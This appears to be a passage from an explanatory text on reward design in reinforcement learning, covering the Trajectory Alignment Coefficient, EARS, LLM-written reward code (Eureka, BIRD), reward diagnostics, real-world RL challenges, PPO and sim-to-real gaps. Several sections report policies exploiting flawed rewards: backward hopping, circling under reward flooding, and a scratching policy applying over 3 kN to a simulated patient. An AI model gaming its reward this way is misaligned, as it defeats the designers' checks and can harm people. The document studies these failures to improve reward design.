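### Checking a reward against an expert's ranking

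Comparisons can also test a reward that an engineer wrote by hand. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* for this purpose. (A trajectory is the record of one run.) It applies a version of Kendall's τ, the rank correlation that Booth and colleagues used to compare rewards, to an expert's ranking of runs and the ranking by return:

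$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by return, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only in the expert's ranking.

Knox's driving example provides four items to rank: a successful drive (with a return of 10), a parked car (0), a crash (−50) and a car that crashes on one drive in ten (4 on average). These are the six pairs:

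| Pair | Expert prefers | Higher return | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, parked | Success | Success | Yes |
| Success, one crash in ten | Success | Success | Yes |
| Success, crash | Success | Success | Yes |
| Parked, one crash in ten | Parked | One crash in ten | No |
| Parked, crash | Parked | Parked | Yes |
| One crash in ten, crash | One crash in ten | One crash in ten | Yes |

With no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Raising the crash penalty above 90 corrects the fourth pair and brings the coefficient to 1.

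The coefficient counts every pair equally. Suppose an expert ranks four deliveries from best to worst, where the first takes five minutes, the second takes six, the third never starts and the fourth injures somebody. A reward that swaps only the first two gets a coefficient of 0.67, and so does a reward that swaps only the last two. An engineer therefore needs to check which pairs the reward orders differently from the expert, as well as the coefficient.

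Calculating the coefficient does not require training a policy, unlike the usual way of testing a reward, so the result does not depend on the quirks of one training algorithm. Potential-based reward shaping does not change the coefficient, as long as the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

Muslimani and colleagues ran a study with 11 practitioners on the Hungry-Thirsty task. Each participant saw a ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranked runs, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. Their average rating of the mental workload on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the coefficient and chart.

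The improvement is large, but the test favoured the coefficient because the researchers used the task metric both to produce the "expert's" ranking and to decide which reward had trained better agents. The study shows that practitioners can use the coefficient and that it predicted training results in this task. A real expert would rank less consistently and need time to do it.

A second study came closer to real design work. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulator in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of clips. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for designers who had seen the coefficient and 20% for those who had seen only the returns. The second group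 had five members, and its reported average and standard error match a case in which one designer's agent always succeeded and the other four always failed. The result is encouraging but rests on very few people. Those who saw the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

To avoid this labour, Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, which they call Soft-TAC:

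$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y\tanh\bigl(\alpha(G_1-G_2)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here *y* is 1 if the expert prefers the first run and −1 if they prefer the second, and α sets how sharply the score responds to a difference in return. Soft-TAC differs from the cross-entropy loss mainly in how it treats pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. If the model puts a pair in the wrong order by 5 points, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the difference in return is 99% of its maximum size. With α = 1, the same gradient for Soft-TAC is less than 0.02% of its maximum, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

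In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, researchers labelled 1,429 pairs by lap time, without asking people, and learned one weight, the reward for progress along the track. No single value fitted every pair. With cross-entropy loss, the pairs that did not fit offset the others and the weight stopped at 0.5, while with Soft-TAC it reached 7.0. Cars trained with the Soft-TAC reward averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the game's default reward. Ignoring persistent disagreements between the learned reward and the labels helps when the labels are wrong. But when the reward lacks a feature the expert cares about, those disagreements may be the only evidence of the omission.

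Learned rewards still fell well short of rewards designed for the task. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70% of the time and those trained with cross-entropy 50%, a difference that chance could explain. Agents trained on the simulator's own reward landed there 100% of the time. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on the two learned rewards scored about 1,011 and 991, while those trained on the true reward scored 2,540. The researchers fitted the learned rewards to thousands of pairs per person, which they derived from people's ratings.

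How well a reward-learning method works also varies between tasks. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports the correlation between learned and true rewards for five methods. One of them, PEBBLE, scored 0.88 when a simulated cheetah had to run and 0.35 when a simulated human figure had to stand. The paper's own method scored lower than PEBBLE on the first task, at 0.60, but higher on the second, at 0.63.

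The amount of data the coefficient needs varies between tasks. In the Hungry-Thirsty task, 12 ranked runs gave nearly the same results as 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient predicted success reliably only above a certain number of comparisons. It also found that its own design experiments, which collected at most 40, probably had too few. A high score also covers only the kinds of behaviour in the sample, and a strong optimiser may find others.

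### Learning a reward without running the system

Collecting real runs for an expert to compare can be slow or dangerous. Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method published in September 2026, uses invented runs instead. It starts with a written description of the task and a list of the quantities the system can observe. A language model plays both a stakeholder and a facilitator in a structured conversation. In these roles, it lists possible objectives, discards those the system cannot measure and writes a short program for each of the rest. Each program becomes a feature of the reward, such as the severity of a lockdown. The model also estimates the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over a run.

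An *imagined trajectory* is a list of such totals, drawn at random from the estimated ranges, so generating one doesn't require a simulator. For the delivery robot, one might be "10 deliveries and 2 collisions" and another "6 deliveries and no collisions". The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

EARS then looks for the pair whose answer is most in doubt. Suppose the manager prefers the run with 6 deliveries and no collisions. A collision must then outweigh more than 2 deliveries. It would be useful to ask about 10 deliveries with 1 collision against 5 with none, because the answer depends on whether a collision outweighs 5 deliveries. Asking about 10 deliveries with 2 collisions against 9 with none would add no information, because every remaining set of weights scores the second run higher. When answers contain no errors,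 EARS uses *linear programming*, a standard way of optimising under linear limits, to check whether some weights consistent with all earlier answers favour one run while others favour the other. When answers may contain errors, it trains ten small networks on them and picks a pair on which the networks' predictions vary widely.

The last step fits a weight for each feature. If the answers are error-free, linear programming finds weights that reproduce all of them. If the answers are noisy, EARS fits the weights using the Bradley–Terry formula.

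Its developers tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving, in simulators that Pan and colleagues had also used. Each task had two target rewards, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measured how closely the learned reward matched the target on 500 real runs. In one set of tests, a program used the target reward to simulate the expert's answers. With 2,000 noisy simulated answers, the coefficients were 0.73 and 0.94 for the pandemic targets, 0.74 and 0.71 for the insulin targets, and 0.90 for the highway target based only on average speed.

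In the other tests, a language model read a description of the target and then answered the questions. The table compares these results with those of a language model that read the same detailed description and wrote the reward directly.

| Target reward | EARS | Reward written directly |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: health, restrictions, stability and political cost | 0.32 | Near 0 |
| Pandemic: the same without political cost | 0.71 | 0.58 |
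| Insulin: mainly health risk | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Highway: speed, following distance and smoothness | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Highway: average speed | 0.97 | 1.00 |

EARS helped most with the first insulin target, where the model did not produce a good formula from the description alone. Neither approach worked well for the more complicated highway target. With a vaguer description of that target, closer to what a person might write, EARS scored about zero and direct writing scored 0.27. On the first pandemic target, simulated answers had led to a score of 0.73, so the features could evidently support a much better reward than the one learned from the language model's answers.

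The features also matter a great deal. When the developers replaced them with the simulator's raw observations, the insulin coefficients fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. If an objective doesn't come up in the opening conversation, it gets no feature, and later comparisons can't add one.

No human expert took part in any of these tests. In practice, an expert would supply either a description of the goal or the comparisons, and the developers do not know whether people can sensibly judge imagined runs, some of which may be physically impossible. They also did not train policies on the learned rewards, because this would have taken too much computation. Pan and colleagues had found in these same simulators that a proxy can correlate with the true reward even when training on it makes behaviour worse, so a high correlation does not show that a learned reward is safe to optimise.

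## Language models that write and revise reward code

EARS uses a language model to propose the features of a reward and fits their weights to comparisons. More often, the model writes the whole reward as a program, researchers train policies on it, and the model then revises it. This automates the trial and error that most practitioners do by hand.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls this process *iterative reward design*. The language model reads a description of the task and usually the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and writes several candidate reward functions. Software checks that each one runs. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on each candidate, and the system scores the policies' behavior. In the simplest version, the system returns the best candidate to the model with a report on its training, and the model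 writes the next batch.

In one run, a language model wrote eight reward functions for training a simulated robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the software check, and PPO trained one policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The system kept the reward function that had produced the best policy and showed the model how that function's terms, such as those for reaching and pressing the button, had changed during training. The model then rewrote the function. Because PPO trained only one policy per function, some of the difference in success rates may be due to chance.

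### Eureka

The method in that run was Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built on an early version of GPT-4. Each search had five rounds of 16 candidates, and they ran five searches per task, so Eureka could try up to 400 rewards. It looks for the reward

$$R^*=\arg\max_R\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\bigr]$$

Here *A*_M(*R*) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces when it trains on reward *R* in environment *M*. *F* is the policy's score on the task metric, which comes from the benchmark rather than from Eureka.

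Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of the benchmarks' human designers on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. That figure seems to include ties, because their detailed results show Eureka doing at least as well on 24 tasks, which is also 83%. They used algorithm settings tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose among hundreds of candidates using the same score that decided the comparison.

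A later test with a much smaller language model was less favourable. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran Eureka ten times on each of five tasks and retrained policies on the final rewards with four new random seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes the chance events in a training run.)

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, average of ten | Eureka, best of ten |
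|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: squared error, in thousandths (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 |
| Hovering: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Four-legged robot: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 |
| Humanoid robot: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 |
| Opening a cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

The average generated reward did worse than the original on all five tasks. The best of ten generated rewards did better than the original on four tasks, but this comparison favors the generated rewards because Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best one using the same scores. They also used a newer simulator and a different learning algorithm from the 2023 study, so the test cannot show which change mattered. They attribute the failure on the cabinet task to source code that did not give the model enough information about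 the goal.

### Thirty design choices, four that clearly help

Researchers have since proposed many variations on Eureka, and each paper usually tests its additions on its own tasks. The benchmark BIRD, published in October 2026, expresses 14 methods as different settings of one program. BIRD's developers compared six of them, Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R\*, CARD and RDA, on tasks from four robotics suites:

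- *Meta-World*: a robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers and moves objects.
- *MuJoCo*: simple simulated bodies run, hop, swim, balance or reach.
- *Assistax*: a robot helps a person with tasks such as eating or scratching an itch.
- *HumanoidBench*: a humanoid robot walks or crawls.

The same language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. CARD also ran on only the first two suites. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates instead of a single winner, did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where it came behind RDA. RDA has no access to the benchmark score and relies on a model that evaluates videos of the policies. No other method consistently beat the rest.

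BIRD's developers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- Judge a candidate by the saved version of its policy that earned the most under that candidate's own reward, not by the last version.
- Give the language model a summary of the feedback.
- Score candidates by whether the policy succeeds at the task.
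- Let the language model see the last four turns of its conversation.

The other 26 had small or inconclusive effects. They include showing the model the simulator's source code, giving it advice on reward design and reporting on each term of the reward separately. Those reports are central to Eureka, and when Ma and colleagues removed them from their system, its average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. The two tests used different tasks and language models, so their results don't contradict each other. But the value of a reward-design technique, like that of a reward, seems to depend on the setting, so an engineer who adds term-by-term reports to another system cannot count on a similar gain.

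The same paper contains a counter-example. Starting from RDA, BIRD's developers tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and arrived at ERA-U, which adds five choices to RDA. A variant, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success measure. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. They kept those places when the four tuning tasks were excluded, and also when all seven tasks used at any point in development were excluded.

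A procedure tuned on tasks with drawers and pegs also worked well for other kinds of robot, though older methods had the highest average on seven of the 20 tasks where the methods' results differed. All the tasks were simulated robotics, and the developers did not vary the language model. The procedure wrote a new reward for each task, and nobody reused a finished reward from one task in another.

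### Higher scores without a better reward

Eureka's formula shows why a high score is weak evidence that a reward specifies the task well. The search keeps a reward if training on it produces a high-scoring policy, without checking how the reward ranks policies that training never reached. The winning reward may also be overfitted to its learning context.

BIRD's developers measured how far the best reward from each round was from the benchmark's reference reward. Their measure is 0 when two rewards have the same best policies, and it is unaffected by potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.2 to 0.3 for generated rewards and 0.65 for random ones. Over five rounds, the search found better policies, but the average distance rose slightly for every method tested. The distance had almost no correlation with the benchmark score (−0.08).

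A check during ERA-U's development tested whether each candidate reward scored an expert demonstration higher than random behaviour. All of the roughly 600 candidates passed, so the check was evidently too easy to identify rewards that would train poor policies.

Changing only the random seed can expose overfitting. Cardenoso and Caarls built LEARN-Opt, a system in which language models write the measures of success as well as the reward code. On the cabinet task, policies trained on its rewards kept the drawer open for an average of 36% of steps with the seed used in the search, but only 15% with new seeds. Eureka did not show this pattern in the same tests.

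The benchmark score can also be a poor measure of what people want. Two of BIRD's developers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each one completed its task. The table shows both the scores and the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, along with their rank correlation.

| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
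| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations have different explanations. In Assistax, raters were too generous because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target. In HumanoidBench, they were harsher than the benchmark because the robots' flailing didn't resemble walking or crawling. Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and raters found all nine unnatural. To check that the reward was at fault and not the training, BIRD tested two handwritten policies. One hopped backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

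In the most alarming case, a policy for scratching a person's itch scored well on the Assistax reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That much force would cause severe pain, but it isn't visible in a video.

The ratings come from only two people, who knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on the 24 clips that both rated for completion, and at 0.54 on 17 clips for naturalness, meaning how far the robot behaved as the rater expected. The figure of 0.26 for HumanoidBench is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.47, and covers only two tasks. The backward hopping is better evidence than the correlation, because one such policy is enough to show that the reward is flawed.

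Replacing the score with an AI judge introduces other errors. The model that judged the videos was about as accurate as the people on poor policies, but on high-scoring ones its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the people. A search that relies on this judge therefore gets its least reliable ratings when comparing good policies.

### Diagnosing a reward that fails

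*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats generated rewards as programs to debug. Its main tests used small grid worlds in which an agent must complete several steps in order, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal, and earns nothing until the end. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the shaping rewards.

Two faults recurred. In *reward flooding*, small rewards at every step together outweigh the reward for finishing. One generated function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and finished the task only about 5% of the time. In other cases, the language model got details of the simulator wrong, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. A third, rarer fault was bonuses too small to guide the agent.

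After a trial of 500 practice runs, the software looks for three warning signs:

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Average reward above 0.5 but success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Average reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Learning has stalled | Success between 10% and 70%, with less than 5 points of improvement, after more than 1,000 runs |

The third warning could never appear in the standard grid-world tests because the trial stops too early. The language model receives any warnings along with its code and the training figures, and can revise the reward up to three times.

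In one example, the first version of the reward code gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. The model removed the per-step reward and, after further revisions, added a penalty for standing still too long. The success rate rose from 29% to 67% and then 78% in the trials, and reached 99% with the final version. The last figure comes from a training run six times as long, so the final increase can't be attributed entirely to the new code.

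Average success on the key-and-door task was 2.3% without shaping, 58.3% with the model's first attempt and 97.6% after revision. In a corridor task, it was 11.7%, 31.2% and 86.7%. However, the model had a list of common faults when it revised the rewards but not when it first wrote them. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test in which three language models received the same list and a full description of the simulator for their first attempt. Revision then changed average success by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another search with the same number of language-model calls but no warnings did about as well. Much of the original gain may have come from telling the model about common faults.

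The diagnostics also failed on simulated running tasks, which have no point at which the robot succeeds. The software recorded a success rate of zero and an average reward of around 2,000, so it flagged reward hacking every time, and the language model removed useful terms in response. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one based on whether the return was rising or falling, which stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the results. For the one-legged Hopper, the original revision process reached a return of 525, while training on the simulator's own reward for the same total number of runs reached 882.

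### What is left for the domain expert

Somebody still has to say what counts as success. Ma and colleagues took their measures from benchmarks, but a hospital that wants a delivery robot has no ready-made measure. LEARN-Opt can write its own measures from a task description, but when Cardenoso and Caarls supplied measures by hand, its average results with new seeds improved on four of the five tasks, clearly on two and slightly on the other two. They also had to compile the task descriptions from documentation and source code.

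Experts can also tell the model which quantities matter. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from a human-written reward, the result beat both that reward and Eureka from scratch on every task they tested this way. They suggest that designers usually know which variables are relevant but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. A language model can help write the formula, but it may omit a limit on the force applied to a patient's arm if neither the description nor the score covers that force.

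Watching the trained policy remains important too. Ma and colleagues had a person describe in words what was wrong with a running humanoid's gait, and Eureka revised the reward accordingly. Most of the 20 people who compared the two gaits preferred the new one, which was more stable but slightly slower, so a search that scored only speed would have kept the original. In the BIRD study, people noticed that some camera angles hid the outcome the AI judge was supposed to score, and the developers had to remake those videos.

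## How application areas differ as learning problems

Most of the reward searches in the BIRD study trained 40 policies each and discarded nearly all of them. In a simulator, a failed policy wastes only computing time, but a hospital can't try 40 treatment policies on its patients and keep the best. Every learning algorithm relies on assumptions about what it may try, what it can observe and how soon results arrive, and different application areas violate different ones. A technique can therefore fail in a new area even when the reward is correct.

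*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) listed nine ways in which real systems differ from the usual research setting. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) built eight of them into simulated tasks and measured how well two standard algorithms performed.

### Nine challenges

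Three of the challenges limit the data. A real system usually exists in one copy and runs no faster than real time, so the learner gets few attempts. One time step can last an hour in a factory or months in medicine. Often the learner can't make any attempts of its own and has only an earlier controller's records. The number of possible states and actions may also be huge, as in a recommender system that chooses among millions of items. However, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that millions of related actions are easier to learn than a few hundred unrelated ones, because the learner has to try each unrelated action separately.

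Application areas also differ in their delays, in how much of the state is hidden, and in how quickly the policy must act. Sensor readings, motor responses and rewards can all arrive late. Much of the state can be hidden, such as the wear on a joint or whether a customer looked at a recommendation. A recommender system has milliseconds to choose an action, while a building's heating system has minutes. A method that plans by simulating many possible futures may therefore suit the building but be too slow for the recommender.

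Safety limits restrict which actions the learner may take, and on a real system they apply during training as well as afterwards. Old records rarely show where the limits are, because the previous controller seldom broke them, and operators often take them for granted and never mention them. Designers can add a separate safety controller, as the Manchester traffic-light study did. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that a policy trained without information about the limits may come to rely on this controller to correct it.

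The last two challenges concern the objective. Real systems have several goals, often poorly specified. Good average performance may not be enough, since a factory needs its controller to work on every robot. Operators also want to understand what goal a policy's actions serve and why it failed, but the reward normally doesn't cover explainability. It is the only challenge that the 2020 tests left out.

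### What two algorithms lost in 2020

The tests used four simulated bodies: a cart that swings up a pole, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two of the strongest algorithms for such tasks at the time, D4PG and DMPO, on each body. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, and they repeated it with five random seeds.

Even without added difficulties, the algorithms differed in how much data they needed. Their final scores were almost identical on three of the four bodies, but DMPO did almost ten times worse than D4PG by the researchers' measure of reward lost before training settled. Slower learning like this would mean more computing time for someone training a video game player, but more spoiled products for a factory.

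Learning from records was much harder. The algorithms had access only to saved episodes from partly trained policies, between 100 and 20,000 of them. D4PG failed on all four bodies. Critic regularized regression, an algorithm designed for fixed records, reached a decent level with the walker and the four-legged robot but failed with the other two. More records made little difference.

A likely reason for D4PG's failure is that the learner overestimates the value of actions missing from the records. Suppose the delivery robot's old controller never used the goods lift. The new learner has to estimate the lift's value, and if the estimate is too high, its policy will choose the lift. A learner that can try the lift will soon correct the estimate because the lift is slow, but one with only the records can't. The error then spreads to its estimates for every place from which the robot could reach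 the lift.

Delays in actions or observations quickly lowered the scores. With an action delay of three steps, the state doesn't show the three commands that have been sent but not yet carried out, so it no longer contains everything that affects what happens next. Adding recent commands to the state can fix this, as Hester and Stone did for a vehicle with slow brakes. Reward delays did less harm. For most of the bodies, scores didn't fall much until the delay reached 100 steps, but the humanoid's fell sooner.

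Faulty sensors also lowered the final scores considerably, whether they froze at an old reading or dropped out. A few dropouts did more harm than a few frozen readings. Adding as many as 100 meaningless readings hardly affected the final scores, though it sometimes slowed learning. The number of readings was generally a poor guide to difficulty. The four-legged robot has 78 readings and 12 controls, while the walker has 18 and 6, but the algorithms learned to control the four-legged robot faster because it falls over less easily.

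Dulac-Arnold and colleagues published the separate effects of delays and faulty sensors only as graphs, but they gave figures for tests that combined most of the difficulties. These are D4PG's average scores, where 1,000 is the maximum:

| Difficulties | Cart and pole | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
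| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

The easy setting delayed actions and observations by three steps and rewards by ten. It also added slight noise, ten meaningless readings, small changes to the body and a 1% chance of a brief sensor fault. Each difficulty alone had left the scores close to their best, but together they lowered the walker's score by 48% and the humanoid's by 89%. An engineer who tests a technique against one difficulty at a time could therefore badly misjudge how it will do against all of them.

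These results are six years old, and neither algorithm was designed for such conditions. The results show what can happen when someone moves a successful algorithm to a new setting without adapting it. A better-suited algorithm might lose much less.

### Four areas compared

The table gives typical conditions in four areas, though individual projects vary.

| | Video game | Robot arm | Hospital treatment policy | Language-model training |
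|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | A little computing time | Robot time, wear and supervision | Possible harm to a patient, so training mostly uses old records | Computing time to write and score an answer |
| Length of a run | Minutes of play, often thousands of steps | Seconds to minutes | Hours to months | One answer, from a few words to many thousands |
| Frequency of reward | Often many times per game, but rare in some games | At the end, unless engineers add shaping | At the end for survival, or throughout for an organ-failure score | Usually once, at the end |
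| Safety limits | None | Joint angles, speed and contact force | Doses, allergies and drug interactions | Few for plain text, more when the model can use tools |
| Simulator | The game itself | Available, but poor for soft objects and some kinds of contact | None that doctors could rely on to test a treatment | Tests can check code directly, but a reward model only imitates human judgement |

A technique that needs millions of attempts can suit a game but be useless in a hospital. Using hospital methods in a game would also be a mistake, because they severely restrict learning to avoid risks that the game doesn't have.

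### PPO in robots and language models

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an example of a technique that carried over to a new area with parts that area may not need. Schulman and colleagues introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on simulated robots and Atari video games. Developers later used it to train chatbots on human preferences.

PPO has two parts that matter here. The first is a *value function*, usually a neural network that estimates the return from each state. Subtracting this estimate from the return that followed an action gives the *advantage*, *A*, which measures how much better the action did than expected. The second part, *clipping*, limits how much the policy gains from changing an action's probability in one round of training. For each action, PPO maximises

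$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with a probability of 10% did better than expected. Raising its probability to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further has no added benefit.

PPO's value function and clipping are both useful for a robot that is learning to walk. The return after any one action also depends on hundreds of later steps, so it is a noisy measure of that action, and the value function removes some of the noise. Clipping makes it less likely that one bad update will ruin the policy. This matters because PPO learns from data collected by its current policy, and a robot that can no longer stand collects very little useful data.

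*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) argued that chatbot training needs much less of PPO's machinery, such as clipping and the value network. The model already writes fluent answers before reinforcement learning starts, so an update is less likely to ruin it. The reward model also scores only the finished answer, so the whole answer can count as one action. In the paper's experiments, clipping, which PPO uses to limit large updates, took effect less than 5% of the time. Simpler methods without a value network produced summaries and chat replies that won comparisons more often than PPO's did.

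One of these simpler methods has the model write *k* answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

Suppose a model answers the same prompt four times, and two answers earn a reward of 1 while the other two earn 0. If each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three, each good answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and each bad one has 0 − 2/3, or −0.67. This method works because a developer can give the model the same prompt as often as needed. A physical robot can't return to the same state four times in the middle of a stumble, so a learned estimate of expected reward is more useful in robotics.

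Later practice supports dropping the value network more clearly than dropping clipping. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, with GRPO, which also compares several answers to the same question and has no value network. But GRPO kept clipping, as did ByteDance's 2025 method DAPO, which raised the upper clipping limit so that the probability of unlikely words could increase faster. Clipping matters more when developers make several updates from one batch of answers, because the model moves further from the version that generated them.

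The value network may still be useful for long answers. VAPO, another ByteDance method from 2025, restored it and trained it before the main training began. VAPO's reported score on a mathematics competition was about 60, compared with 50 for DAPO from the same starting model. VAPO also made other changes, so the value network can't explain the whole improvement. But a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it receives a reward, which makes its task more like the robot's than the short summarization tasks in the 2024 experiments were.

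### What a simulator gets wrong

When trials are costly, engineers often train in a simulator and then move the policy to the real system. The policy usually does worse there. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the loss as the difference between its scores on the same measure:

$$G(\pi)=\psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-\psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

If the delivery robot completes 95% of its trips in the simulator and 70% in the building, the gap is 25 percentage points. Liu and colleagues divide the causes into four kinds, which the delivery robot could meet as follows:

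| Difference | In the simulator | In the building | Common remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The robot knows its exact position | Its laser scanner misses a glass door | Vary the simulated readings, or combine several sensors |
| Action | The wheels respond at once | They slip and start late | Add noise and delays in training |
| Transition | Floors are smooth and people keep walking | Carpet slows the robot and people stop in front of it | Vary the simulated physics, or correct it with real data |
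| Reward | Reaching the desk counts as a delivery | The parcel fell off on the way | Use real runs to correct the reward |

A difference in dynamics can change the reward a robot earns, even when the reward function is the same. If the robot's wheels start late, it ends up somewhere unexpected and may then earn a different reward.

Liu and colleagues also list potential-based shaping as a remedy for differences in reward. Shaping can make a sparse simulated reward easier to learn from, but it can't correct a reward that ranks the wrong policy first.

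Differences in transitions alone can break a policy. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG on the standard versions of their four bodies, then changed properties such as the pole's length or the friction on the ground. In many cases the trained policy failed completely.

Similar differences arise when language models use software tools. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which models received requests in several languages but had to call tools that required English values. GPT-5 made errors on 13.5% of English requests and 28.5% of Chinese ones, while Qwen3-Next-80B made errors on 5.5% and 46.5%. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool but entered a value in Chinese, which the tool couldn't use.

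Unfamiliarity with a language doesn't seem to explain these errors, since all five models in the study made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo is much rarer online. The four categories also overlap. Liu and colleagues class these errors as a difference in observation, because the request comes in an unexpected language, but one could equally call them a difference in action, because the tool rejects the command. Their paper proposes a research programme and does not test whether remedies from robotics would solve the problem.

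### Training on varied simulators

A common remedy, *domain randomisation*, changes the simulator during training so that the policy can't depend on one exact set of conditions. The delivery robot might train with different floor friction on every run. Robotics engineers usually combine this with PPO, and it was unclear whether other algorithms would perform as well under this variation.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik et al., 2026) compared PPO with SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks. SAC stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan. Both generally needed fewer simulated steps than PPO to reach a good score.

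The algorithms often ranked differently by training time than by number of steps. PPO collected experience from 2,048 simulators at once, so it could use far more experience and still finish sooner. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, PPO needed clearly more steps than SAC and TD-MPC2 but reached a high score in less time. An engineer with a fast simulator might therefore choose PPO, while one who has to train on a single real robot might choose SAC or TD-MPC2.

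The comparison of times favours PPO because SAC and TD-MPC2 each used one simulator at a time. Hamed and colleagues chose these setups because they are common in practice, and they note that other researchers are developing parallel versions of SAC. The result applies to these algorithms as they are usually run and may not hold for other setups.

To test randomisation, they trained policies with no variation and with four increasingly wide ranges of variation. In the narrowest range, body mass varied from 0.85 to 1.15 times its normal value, and in the widest from 0.5 to 1.8 times. Damping, motor strength, friction and limb length also varied. They then tested the policies in 15 environments close to normal and 15 further away, where mass was 15% to 30% above or below normal.

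All three algorithms could benefit from randomisation, and none benefited consistently more than the others. The two widest randomisation ranges covered all the more distant test environments, but policies trained on them didn't consistently beat those trained on narrower ranges. On the finger task, the narrowest range worked well in the distant environments even though it included none of them. A wide range prepares a policy for more conditions, but makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice for each condition.

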